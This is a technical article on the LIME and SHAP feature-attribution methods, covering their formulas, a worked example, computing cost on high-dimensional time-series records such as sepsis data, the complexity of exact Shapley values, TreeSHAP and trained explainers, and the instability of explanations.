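# LIME and SHAP on high-dimensional and time-series inputs: computing cost and unstable explanations

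## How LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Both take the input behind one prediction, remove parts of it in many combinations, run the model on each altered version, and estimate from the changes in output how much each part contributed. Each part receives a signed score called its *attribution*. If a hospital model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a high temperature might receive an attribution of +0.25 and a normal blood pressure −0.05, meaning that the temperature raised the predicted probability and the blood pressure slightly lowered it.

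These explanations are *local*, meaning that each concerns one prediction and may not hold for another patient. They are also *model-agnostic* because the method needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network and on a forest of decision trees.

Local explanations are useful largely because they can reveal problems that accuracy figures hide. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. An explanation of one of its predictions listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the influential words, though they have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a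 quirk of the dataset that the held-out posts shared, so relying on it did not lower the test score.

Model-agnostic methods are practical because they work without access to a model's internals. Some other explanation methods need that access because they use a network's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its inputs). In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain fraud-detection models at the company Feedzai. They could not use gradients because they had to support many kinds of deployment and might reach a model only through an interface that returns predictions.

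Both methods are still widely used. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) puts their combined citations at more than 100,000 and calls them the most common explanation methods in practice. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies and found SHAP in 21 and LIME in about 11. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 language-technology experts, of whom eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME.

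SHAP is a family of algorithms, so counts of SHAP use do not show which algorithm each study used. Some are fast and exact but work only on particular models, such as decision trees. *KernelSHAP* is the model-agnostic one, and it has to handle arbitrary models and large inputs. In *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 journal articles on numerical prediction. They counted SHAP in 35 and listed KernelSHAP by name in only one. Tree-based models were among the most frequent in that sample, so much of the SHAP use probably did not involve KernelSHAP.

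### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME first needs a list of the parts of the input that will receive attributions. These are usually words in a text, columns in a table, and superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. A general term for them, from game theory, is *players*. The choice of players limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. The presence or absence of individual superpixels cannot explain that prediction, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

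The procedure then generates altered inputs. Each one keeps some players at their real values and removes the rest, and the set kept is a *coalition*. LIME records a coalition as a vector z′ of ones (kept) and zeros (removed). The original version draws a random number of players to keep, then picks that many at random. Since most models cannot accept an input with missing parts, removed players need replacement values, called the *background*. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, describes the usual choices: a word is deleted or replaced with a placeholder, a superpixel is set to a reference value such as the mean pixel intensity, and a table column is set to a fixed reference value or a random draw from a suitable distribution.

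Next, LIME runs the model f on every altered input z and stores the output f(z). The number of coalitions evaluated for one explanation is the *budget*. Each sample also gets a weight according to its closeness to the original input x:

πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here D is a distance, such as cosine distance for text, and σ is the *kernel width*, which sets how fast a sample's weight falls with distance from x. A sample with most players removed therefore counts for less than one with nearly all of them intact. The choice of σ has large effects when there are many inputs.

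The last step fits a small linear model g to the weighted samples, with one coefficient per player. The coefficients are the attributions. In full, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the samples. The squared term measures how badly g reproduces the model near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for any g with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for all others, because a reader cannot take in hundreds of weights at once. Solving that problem exactly is intractable. They approximate it by first selecting K players with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitting those K by ordinary least squares.

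LIME assumes that a linear model g can approximate f well near x. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear g will be faithful if f is strongly nonlinear even in that region. They suggest measuring how well g fits f on the samples and showing the result to the user.

### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one term per feature. To find which attributions of this form satisfy a few reasonable requirements, Lundberg and Lee used Lloyd Shapley's 1953 result on how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, which here are the features.

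Let M be the number of players, and let v(S) be the model's output when the coalition S keeps its real values and background values replace everything else. With several background rows, v(S) is the average output over them. Now start from the empty coalition and add the players one at a time in some order. Each player changes the output by some amount on arrival. The size of the change generally depends on who is already there, so a single order would be arbitrary. A player's *Shapley value* is its average change over all M! orders:

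φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change that i makes by joining S.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, set out the four properties that single out this formula:

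- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(all players) − v(no players).
- Symmetry: two players that make the same change to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal attributions.
- Null player: a player that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Efficiency, the property that SHAP users encounter most directly, means that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the background prediction. Lundberg and Lee call their version "local accuracy", and a plainer name is *additivity*. Even with this property, the model and the input alone do not determine the attributions, because v also depends on the background. Whitehouse and colleagues note that the most common SHAP software fills in removed inputs without regard to the values kept,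 whereas the 2017 definition conditioned on those values, and the two can give different results.

### A worked example with three inputs

For example, the model f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₃ can be explained at the input (1, 1, 1) against a background of zero for every feature. The three features form 2³ = 8 subsets, called coalitions.

| Inputs kept | Altered input | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
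| x₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| x₂ | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| x₃ | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | (1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| x₁, x₃ | (1, 0, 1) | 10 |
| x₂, x₃ | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | (1, 1, 1) | 12 |

With M = 3, the weight in the Shapley formula is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining either coalition of one, and 1/3 for joining the coalition of two. For x₁ this gives

φ₁ = ⅓(4 − 0) + ⅙(6 − 2) + ⅙(10 − 0) + ⅓(12 − 2) = 7

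The input x₂ adds 2 whenever it arrives, so φ₂ = 2 without further calculation. For x₃,

φ₃ = ⅓(0 − 0) + ⅙(10 − 4) + ⅙(2 − 2) + ⅓(12 − 6) = 3

The three values sum to 12, which is the prediction of 12 minus the background prediction of 0.

The term 6x₁x₃ contributes nothing unless both inputs are present, so whichever of the two is added later is credited with all 6. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each receives 3 on average. The total for x₁ is therefore 4 + 3, and x₃ receives 3 even though it has no effect by itself. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give the general formula for a function written as a sum of such joint terms, which divides each term equally among the inputs in it.

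### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

Listing every coalition is easy for three players and hopeless for hundreds, as their number doubles with each player added. KernelSHAP gets around this by a detour through LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression of the LIME type returns exact Shapley values, provided that it has no complexity penalty, includes every coalition and gives a coalition of size |S| the weight

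π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. In practice this turns into two constraints: the regression has to reproduce the background prediction and the actual prediction exactly. The constraints enforce additivity at any budget.

We can check this with the example. With M = 3, the weight is 2 / (3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 for coalitions of one and of two, so all six coalitions in the middle of the table count equally. The regression must find three numbers that sum to 12 and whose sums within each coalition are as close as possible to the six outputs 4, 2, 0, 6, 10 and 2. The values 7, 2 and 3 predict 7, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 5. Four of these predictions are too high by 3 and two are exact, for a total squared error of 36, and no other three numbers that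 sum to 12 do better. The fit describes the model poorly because the model is not linear, but the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

With more players, the weights become very uneven. For M = 15, a coalition of one has weight 1/15 and a coalition of seven has weight 1/25,740. Coalitions that are almost empty or almost full have by far the largest weights, and both extremes count equally. LIME's kernel instead favours only the samples close to the full input.

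That difference changes the answer even without random sampling. Suppose LIME uses all eight coalitions of the example once each, keeps all three coefficients, and has a kernel width at which a sample's weight halves with every removed input (σ ≈ 1.2 if D is the straight-line distance between the vectors of ones and zeros). The fitted coefficients are then 8, 2 and 4, with a constant of −2.67. The coefficients sum to 14, so the linear model predicts 11.33 for the full input, while the true output is 12. Under these weights x₁ and x₃ each get 4 from a joint term worth 6, because the heavily weighted samples usually contain both. A different kernel width would give different numbers. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME because its weights are chosen by judgement and the resulting attributions can violate additivity. A defender could reply that LIME is meant to describe the model's behaviour near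 x, not to divide up the prediction.

For larger inputs, KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of coalitions and solves the regression on that sample alone, so the attributions are estimates. As Fumagalli and colleagues point out, these estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the sample approaches all 2ᴹ coalitions, but practical samples are often many orders of magnitude smaller.

### How a time series becomes a list of inputs

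Neither the LIME objective nor the Shapley formula refers to time. Both need a list of players, and the usual way to get one from a time series is to flatten it. A record of D variables at L time steps is a table with D × L cells. Flattening lists all variables at the first time step, then all variables at the second, and so on. With 25 variables over 24 hourly steps, the third variable at hour 5 is at position 4 × 25 + 3 = 103 in a list of 600.

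In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used the records of 15,309 patients, 1,221 of whom developed sepsis, from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible intensive-care database. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a running summary forward, on 25 variables at 24 time steps. LIME reshaped each patient's table into a vector of 600 inputs, so each attribution belongs to one variable at one hour. For one patient, their stabilised version of LIME selected the most recent temperatures and the latest pH and potassium values.

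The list no longer shows which cells are neighbours. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore treat a patient's temperature at hour 23 as no more related to the temperature at hour 24 than to the potassium level at hour 2. The software restores the table before each call to the model, so the model still receives its input in the proper order, but the explanation method treats the 600 cells as separate features and may remove them in any combination.

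One shortcut for recurrent networks is to freeze the running summary and explain only the latest time step, which keeps the list short but leaves the past out of the explanation. In the account-takeover model that Bento and colleagues studied, the latest event contributed on average only 41% of the score when the model predicted fraud, so the shortcut would have missed most of what drove those predictions. Their own method can shorten the list by treating a whole event, or one variable across all events, as a single player, but the explanation is then less detailed. If every cell is a player, the sepsis model has 2⁶⁰⁰ coalitions, a number with 181 digits, compared with eight in the worked example.

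## What an explanation costs to compute

SHAP needs exponentially many model outputs only when it computes exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model, and its reputation for exponential computation comes from confusing this with sampling. The exact computation needs an output for every coalition of players, which means about a million outputs for 20 players and more than a billion for 30. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, calls exact evaluation generally infeasible above 20 inputs. On large inputs, KernelSHAP and LIME only sample coalitions, so a budget of 5,000 means 5,000 coalitions whether the input has 30 parts or 7,000.

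If the budget stays fixed, adding players increases the *sampling error* in each attribution, the gap between the estimate and the value computed from all coalitions, because the same 5,000 outputs are used to estimate more attributions. For a larger input, a user can either raise the budget, which takes more computing time, or leave it unchanged and accept less accurate attributions.

The number of features at which software switches from exact to sampled values depends on the package. By default, the R package *kernelshap* returns exact values for up to 8 features and combines exact calculation with sampling above that. The Python package's default budget, described below, covers every coalition for up to 11 inputs, and its results are estimates above that.

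### The parts of a sampled explanation's cost

KernelSHAP runs the model once per background row for each coalition. Let n be the budget, B the number of background rows, M the number of players and t the time per model call. If each player is a single number stored in the usual 8 bytes, then

model calls = n · B

running time ≈ n · B · t + time for the regression

memory for the altered inputs = 8 · n · B · M bytes

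The memory formula applies when the software holds all altered inputs at once. Processing them in batches lowers peak memory use but doesn't change the number of model calls.

M does not appear in the count of model calls, but a larger input can still raise t. A recurrent network takes longer to read a longer series, and some ways of replacing removed inputs are slow. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains electrocardiograms by treating features of named waves as players. It uses a statistical generator to produce a realistic substitute for each removed wave, so every coalition requires running the generator as well as the model. Going from one recording lead to three raised the number of players from 64 to 104, tripled the number of regions to regenerate for each coalition, and increased the time per explanation from 2.4 to 94.4 seconds.

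The regression is usually the smaller part of the computation. Fitting M coefficients to n coalitions takes on the order of M² · n arithmetic operations, a special case of the formula that Fumagalli and colleagues give for regressions with any number of terms. The regression becomes a serious obstacle if it also includes a term for every pair of inputs, because the number of columns then grows with M² and the number of operations with M⁴.

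### A hospital record with 7,440 inputs

A patient record of 62 variables measured every hour for 120 hours flattens to 62 × 120 = 7,440 inputs. According to the SHAP documentation, KernelSHAP's default number of coalitions is twice the number of inputs plus 2,048, which is 16,928 here. With 100 background rows, explaining one record takes 1,692,800 model calls. The altered records contain 1,692,800 × 7,440 numbers, or about 101 GB at 8 bytes each.

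LIME needs much less computation by default. Its documentation gives a default of 5,000 samples for tables and for the version that flattens time series for recurrent networks, and 1,000 for images. LIME draws one set of replacement values per sample instead of averaging over background rows, so 5,000 samples require 5,000 model calls.

The table compares these settings for one patient. The times assume one millisecond per model call and leave out the regression.

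| Setting | Coalitions | Model calls | Time | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 seconds | 0.3 GB |
| KernelSHAP, default budget, 1 background row | 16,928 | 16,928 | 17 seconds | 1 GB |
| KernelSHAP, default budget, 100 background rows | 16,928 | 1,692,800 | 28 minutes | 101 GB |
| KernelSHAP, 100 coalitions per input, 100 background rows | 744,000 | 74,400,000 | 21 hours | 4.4 TB |

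The last row uses roughly the ratio of coalitions to players at which Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on problems with 14 to 101 players. The default budget comes close to that ratio for a small table with 20 columns, where it is 2,088 coalitions, or 104 per player. For the hospital record it is only 2.3 per player. The Shapley value is an average over the orders in which players can be added. Adding the record's 7,440 players one at a time takes 7,441 evaluations, so the default budget covers only two complete orders.

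The regression for this record takes about 0.9 trillion operations, which a modern processor can finish in well under a minute, so with 100 background rows, model calls take up most of the running time. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or a k-means summary, which replaces the dataset with a few typical rows. Going from 100 rows to one cuts both calls and memory by a factor of 100, but it also changes v(S) and therefore the attributions that the method estimates.

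Since version 0.47 of the package, KernelSHAP by default selects ten features and leaves the rest at zero, so at least 7,430 of the 7,440 cells receive no attribution. The earlier default used a statistical criterion to choose the number of features whenever the sample covered less than 20% of all coalitions. Two hospitals running the same model with different versions of the package could therefore get explanations that include quite different numbers of features.

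LIME also reports ten features by default. To choose them, it first fits all 7,440 coefficients and then keeps the features with the largest weights. But 5,000 samples cannot determine 7,440 coefficients, because infinitely many combinations would fit the samples equally well. LIME uses ridge regression by default, which penalises large coefficients and so always produces a single answer. For this record, the penalty partly determines coefficients that the data would determine in a smaller problem.

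Explaining predictions for 1,000 patients at the default budget with 100 background rows would take a hospital almost 20 days of computing if each model call took one millisecond. The hospital could spread the calls over many machines, or treat each block of hours as a single player so that a smaller budget is enough. It could also look for a method that avoids sampling.

### Which models allow exact values in reasonable time

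When a model's internals are known, algebra can sometimes give exact Shapley values without listing every coalition. Complexity theorists study which models allow this in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They call a problem *hard* (NP-hard, coNP-hard or #P-hard) if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also make it possible to solve a large family of other problems in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for those problems, and most researchers believe none exists.

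The answer depends on how v(S) treats removed inputs. *Baseline* SHAP replaces them with one fixed reference input. *Interventional* SHAP, the version in common software, including KernelSHAP, averages over replacement values drawn without regard to the values kept. *Conditional* SHAP, the 2017 definition, averages only over cases that share the kept values. Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same result if the inputs are statistically independent.

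Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, for independent inputs, computing the attributions is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. It is at least as hard because the attributions are additive, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average output.

The other direction is more surprising, because it replaces exponentially many coalitions with a modest number of averages. In the version for yes-or-no inputs, the proof computes the average output under several altered distributions, each shifting all inputs towards their real values by a different amount. Each average gives one linear equation, whose unknowns are the totals of v(S) over all coalitions of size 0, of size 1, and so on. Solving the equations gives these totals, which are all the Shapley formula needs because a coalition's weight depends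 only on its size. The proof does this twice for each player, once with the player at its real value and once at the alternative.

By this result, explanations are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and networks of sigmoid units (which map their input to the range from 0 to 1). For logistic regression, the hardness applies to explaining the predicted probability. The model's log-odds are a linear function of the inputs, so explaining those is easy.

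*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to all three variants and to sequential models. Its background distributions include hidden Markov models, in which each observation in a sequence depends on an unseen state that changes from step to step. These models can represent dependence between neighbouring hours, and they include independent inputs and a finite list of data rows as special cases. The table gives the results under hidden Markov distributions.

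| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Decision tree, or ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Weighted automaton | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Ensemble whose trees vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Network of sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard |
| Recurrent network with ReLU units | hard | hard | hard |

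A weighted automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and multiplies a running vector by a matrix for each symbol. It resembles a recurrent network without the nonlinear step. Adding a ReLU, a common nonlinear step that turns negative values into zero, makes even baseline SHAP computationally hard. A recurrent sepsis model therefore belongs to a class that probably has no general method for computing SHAP values both quickly and exactly.

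The two rows for tree ensembles differ only in how the trees combine, and the proof for voting ensembles shows why this matters. Marzouk and colleagues start from the classic hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all of m logical conditions. They build one tree per condition, which votes 1 if its condition holds and an extra input is switched on, and add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees votes 1 only if all m conditions hold. The extra input then has a positive Shapley value exactly when the original problem has a solution. Adding outputs instead of counting votes removes this all-or-nothing threshold. For boosted trees, Shapley values are therefore much easier to compute for the raw score than for the final class label.

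SHAP values can also be hard to approximate. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, studied classifiers made up of alternatives, such as "fever and low blood pressure, or confusion and high lactate". They proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can guarantee a small *relative* error for every such classifier. Even deciding which of two features has the larger attribution is hard. KernelSHAP and similar sampling methods can still achieve a small absolute error, but for attributions close to zero, that error can be many times the true value.

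These are all worst-case results about whole classes of models, and exact SHAP values may be easier to compute for a particular trained network than for its class. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that they can be computed in polynomial time for linear recurrent networks, and that with enough parallel processors the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. For binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, the problem is hard even with one hidden layer, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the network's width is bounded. The width appears as an exponent in the running time, so this guarantee has little practical value for a layer of even a hundred units.

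### Why TreeSHAP avoids the exponential cost

TreeSHAP is the SHAP algorithm for decision trees and for ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. SHAP attributions are linear in the model, so the attributions for a sum of trees are the sums of the attributions for each tree. A tree's output is also a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the input reaches it and zero otherwise, so it is enough to compute the attributions for each leaf and add them up.

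A leaf at depth 6 has six tests on the path above it, so at most six inputs decide whether a case reaches it. Suppose a leaf adds 0.6 to the risk score and sits below three tests, on one temperature cell, one lactate cell and one heart-rate cell. The patient passes all three, and the background row passes only the heart-rate test. An altered input then reaches the leaf only if the coalition keeps both temperature and lactate, so those two cells get 0.3 each. Heart rate and the other 7,437 cells of the record get nothing from this leaf.

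In general, suppose that reaching a leaf of value c requires a particular inputs to keep their real values and b others to take background values. Each of the a inputs then receives

c · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

and each of the b inputs receives

−c · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

In the example, a = 2 and b = 0, so the amount is 0.6 · 1/2 = 0.3. Adding these amounts over all leaves gives the exact Shapley values for one background row, and averaging those values over all background rows gives the interventional Shapley values. This avoids the exponential sum because each leaf depends on only a few inputs.

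The original algorithm, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), does not need background rows. When a test involves a removed input, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. It also tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that reaches each leaf. The running time is on the order of T · ℓ · h² for T trees with at most ℓ leaves and depth h. An ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6 needs about 1.2 million elementary steps, regardless of the number of inputs. KernelSHAP's default for the hospital record needs more than 1.2 million complete model calls. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the h² to h.

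This method, known as *path-dependent* SHAP, is fast partly because it defines v(S) in a way that is easy to compute. It does not give exact conditional SHAP values for real datasets. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing those values is #P-hard even for decision trees, so under the usual assumptions no algorithm can compute them exactly in polynomial time.

Using an explicit background dataset makes the definition clearer but slows the computation. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), part of the SHAP package's running time for trees grows with the number of explained rows multiplied by the number of background rows, while in newer algorithms it grows only with their sum. With 10,000 of each, the product is 100 million and the sum is 20,000. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), which introduced one of the newer algorithms, notes that the SHAP package limits this calculation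 to 100 background rows. However, part of the new algorithm's computation grows as 3 to the power of the tree depth, a factor of 729 at depth 6 and about 3.5 billion at depth 20.

For trees of moderate depth, computing time is now a minor concern. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compares tree explainers on a graphics processor in milliseconds per batch. Some users therefore train a tree ensemble to imitate a black-box model and apply TreeSHAP to the ensemble, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes. The attributions are exact for the ensemble, but they can be misleading about the original model wherever the two differ.

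### Explainers trained once and used many times

Neural networks do not have this structure, so another approach is to do most of the computation in advance. FastSHAP, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a second neural network that takes an input and outputs all its attributions in one pass. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses FastSHAP to study models that answer questions about images, because an accurate KernelSHAP estimate can require running such a model thousands of times per input.

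The training goal is the KernelSHAP regression with one network shared across all inputs. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) gives the loss, which in the notation used here is the average of

( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) )²

where the sum runs over the players in S. The average covers inputs x from the training data, output classes, and coalitions S drawn with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights. In each training step, the procedure picks an input and a coalition, runs the original model on the altered input, and compares the change in output with the sum of the predicted attributions of the players kept. It then adjusts the explainer to shrink the difference. It never has to compute a Shapley value for any training example.

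Training saves computation only if the user needs enough explanations. If it uses 15,000 records, 32 coalitions per record and 100 passes through the data, it evaluates 48 million coalitions. With its default number of coalitions for the hospital record, KernelSHAP could produce about 2,800 explanations from the same number of evaluations. Training would therefore soon save computation for a fraud system that scores millions of transactions, but not for a hospital auditing 50 cases.

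The alternative is to compute good reference attributions first and train a network to predict them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classification. It calculates the references with a sampling method chosen for its stability, then trains a language model to output a score for each word. The explainer learns from direct examples, but this requires computing reliable sampled explanations for the whole training set, and the network also learns any errors in them.

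Neither kind of training guarantees attributions that sum correctly for a new input. FastSHAP restores additivity by shifting all the attributions equally. If they fall short of the required total by 0.1, each of 7,440 players receives about 0.000013 more. This corrects the total but doesn't change the ranking of the players, so additivity is not evidence that a trained explainer is accurate.

Menadjiev and colleagues measured how much accuracy a faster method loses on time series. Their full method takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat, and a network trained with the FastSHAP loss is about a thousand times faster, or about 18 milliseconds. They scored both by how well the ranking of the attributions matched the model's response when they removed each player, with 1 as a perfect match. On electrocardiograms, the score fell from 0.872 for the full method to 0.556 for the fast one, and the fast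 one did even worse on synthetic data with little signal. They consider the fast version good enough for real data. That seems generous, since KernelSHAP scored 0.662 on electrocardiograms in their main comparison, although the settings of the two tests may not match exactly.

Some researchers instead build the attributions into the predictive model. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) train a model that outputs an attribution for each input and sums them to make its prediction. Its attributions were significantly more accurate than FastSHAP's on both tables and images, and its predictions on tables were on par with those of leading methods. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses additive models, whose simple form gives the Shapley values immediately. Both approaches require adopting a new model, so they cannot explain one already in use.

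A separate explainer such as FastSHAP works with an existing model, but only the one it was trained on, so each update to a sepsis model would require retraining the explainer. A trained explainer also always returns the same attributions for the same input, which makes its errors harder to notice. With KernelSHAP, a user can rerun the explanation with a new random seed and see how much the attributions change. To find a trained explainer's errors, the user has to retrain it or compare it with a long KernelSHAP run, which takes the computation the explainer was meant to avoid.

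## What it means for an explanation to be unstable

Running KernelSHAP or LIME twice on the same patient's data usually gives two different sets of attributions, because each run draws a new random sample of perturbed inputs. Researchers call this instability, but they also use the word when an explanation changes because someone altered the patient's data slightly, chose another setting or retrained the model. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others.

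### Four kinds of instability

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run instability | the random seed of the explanation | model, input, settings |
| Input sensitivity | the input, slightly | model, settings |
| Dependence on settings | kernel width, background, budget or the encoding of the inputs | underlying case, prediction task |
| Change after retraining | the model | input, settings, training data |

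Sampling causes all repeat-run instability. In KernelSHAP with a fixed background, this instability shrinks as the method samples more coalitions and disappears when it evaluates all of them. The other three kinds persist even when the calculation is exact. For example, TreeSHAP returns the same attributions every time for the same model and patient, but they change if an analyst picks another background or retrains the trees.

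The literature has no fixed terms for the four kinds, so two papers can both report that a method is stable after testing different things. Zhou and colleagues use "stability" for agreement between repeated runs. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) calls disagreement between runs "inconsistency" and uses "unstable" only for explanations that change a lot when the input changes slightly. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) refers to robustness to changes in the input, the model or the settings.

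Settings include choices an analyst makes long before computing the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME on numerical inputs sorted into bins, describes earlier experiments in which binning people's ages changed SHAP importance scores. The scores changed both when the classifier was retrained on the binned data and when it stayed fixed and only the representation of its inputs changed.

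### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

Fixing the random seed makes an explanation reproducible without making it more accurate. Suppose KernelSHAP gives a patient's latest lactate value an attribution of +0.03 with one seed and −0.01 with another. A hospital that always uses the first seed will get +0.03 every time, along with any error in that estimate. An auditor can then reproduce the original report, but the hospital won't see that the sign changes with the seed and so shouldn't be trusted.

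A method that gave every patient the same attributions would pass any stability test but give a doctor no information about an individual patient. Real methods can have a milder form of this problem. In LIME, for example, a strong penalty on large coefficients shrinks all the attributions towards zero, so they vary less between runs even if they don't describe the model any better.

Experiments also show that a less stable explanation method can be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough to provide correct attributions for comparison. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three, but its attributions were the closest to the correct ones. The result may not carry over to a more complex model such as a recurrent network, but it is enough to show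 that stability is not a reliable substitute for accuracy.

Input sensitivity is also hard to interpret because some models do change sharply between similar inputs. Suppose a sepsis model's risk estimate jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 when lactate passes 2.0. Two patients with readings of 1.99 and 2.01 are almost identical, but an accurate explanation should give lactate a much larger attribution for the second. A method that gave both predictions the same explanation would not show the jump.

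Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging the model needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn about the disease needs the influences that hold across similar patients, and so would want explanations even more stable than the model. The second goal seems reasonable, but an explanation built for it partly describes the disease and doesn't fully explain the individual prediction.

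Limits on how much a model's output changes between nearby inputs can also limit how much its explanations change. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the distance between any two nearby inputs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that exact SHAP attributions then change by at most 2√d · L times that distance, where d is the number of input features and distance is measured in a straight line. The factor 2√d is about 49 for 600 features and 173 for 7,440. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of features grows, but the bound is only an upper limit and does not show that SHAP actually becomes more sensitive.

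*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. The bound equals the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the samples around the explained input, and it does not depend on the number of inputs. Doubling the spread halves the bound, but it also makes the explanation cover a wider region and therefore less specific to the individual case.

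### Measures of instability

Most measures of repeat-run stability compare every pair of runs and average the results. Twenty runs give 190 pairs.

The *Jaccard index* compares the sets of top features, A and B, from two runs:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten features that share eight contain twelve distinct features, so their Jaccard index is 8/12 = 0.67. The index ignores order within each list and does not correct for chance. Two random sets of five features score about 0.10 on average when drawn from 30 features and about 0.005 when drawn from 600.

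Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two indices that run from 0 to 100. The *variables stability index* (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, so the two lists above score 80. The *coefficients stability index* (CSI) compares the sizes of the attributions. Each run that selects a feature gives a 95% confidence interval for that feature's coefficient, and the CSI is the share of pairs of these intervals that overlap, averaged over the features.

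The CSI is a lenient test. With few samples, the intervals are wide and overlap easily. If the intervals describe the sampling noise correctly and are equally wide, only about 0.6% of pairs fail to overlap, whatever the number of samples. A high CSI shows that the coefficients vary no more than their intervals imply, but this variation may still be large.

Visani and colleagues tested both indices on a credit-risk model trained on 39,418 loan records from Italian lenders. They first reduced the data to 20 features because they expected LIME to fail with many more. They then ran LIME ten times for one applicant, which took about ten seconds. One choice of kernel width and penalty gave high scores, while a poor choice gave inconsistent explanations, which the indices detected. They also note that LIME can give consistent explanations across runs that still approximate the model poorly.

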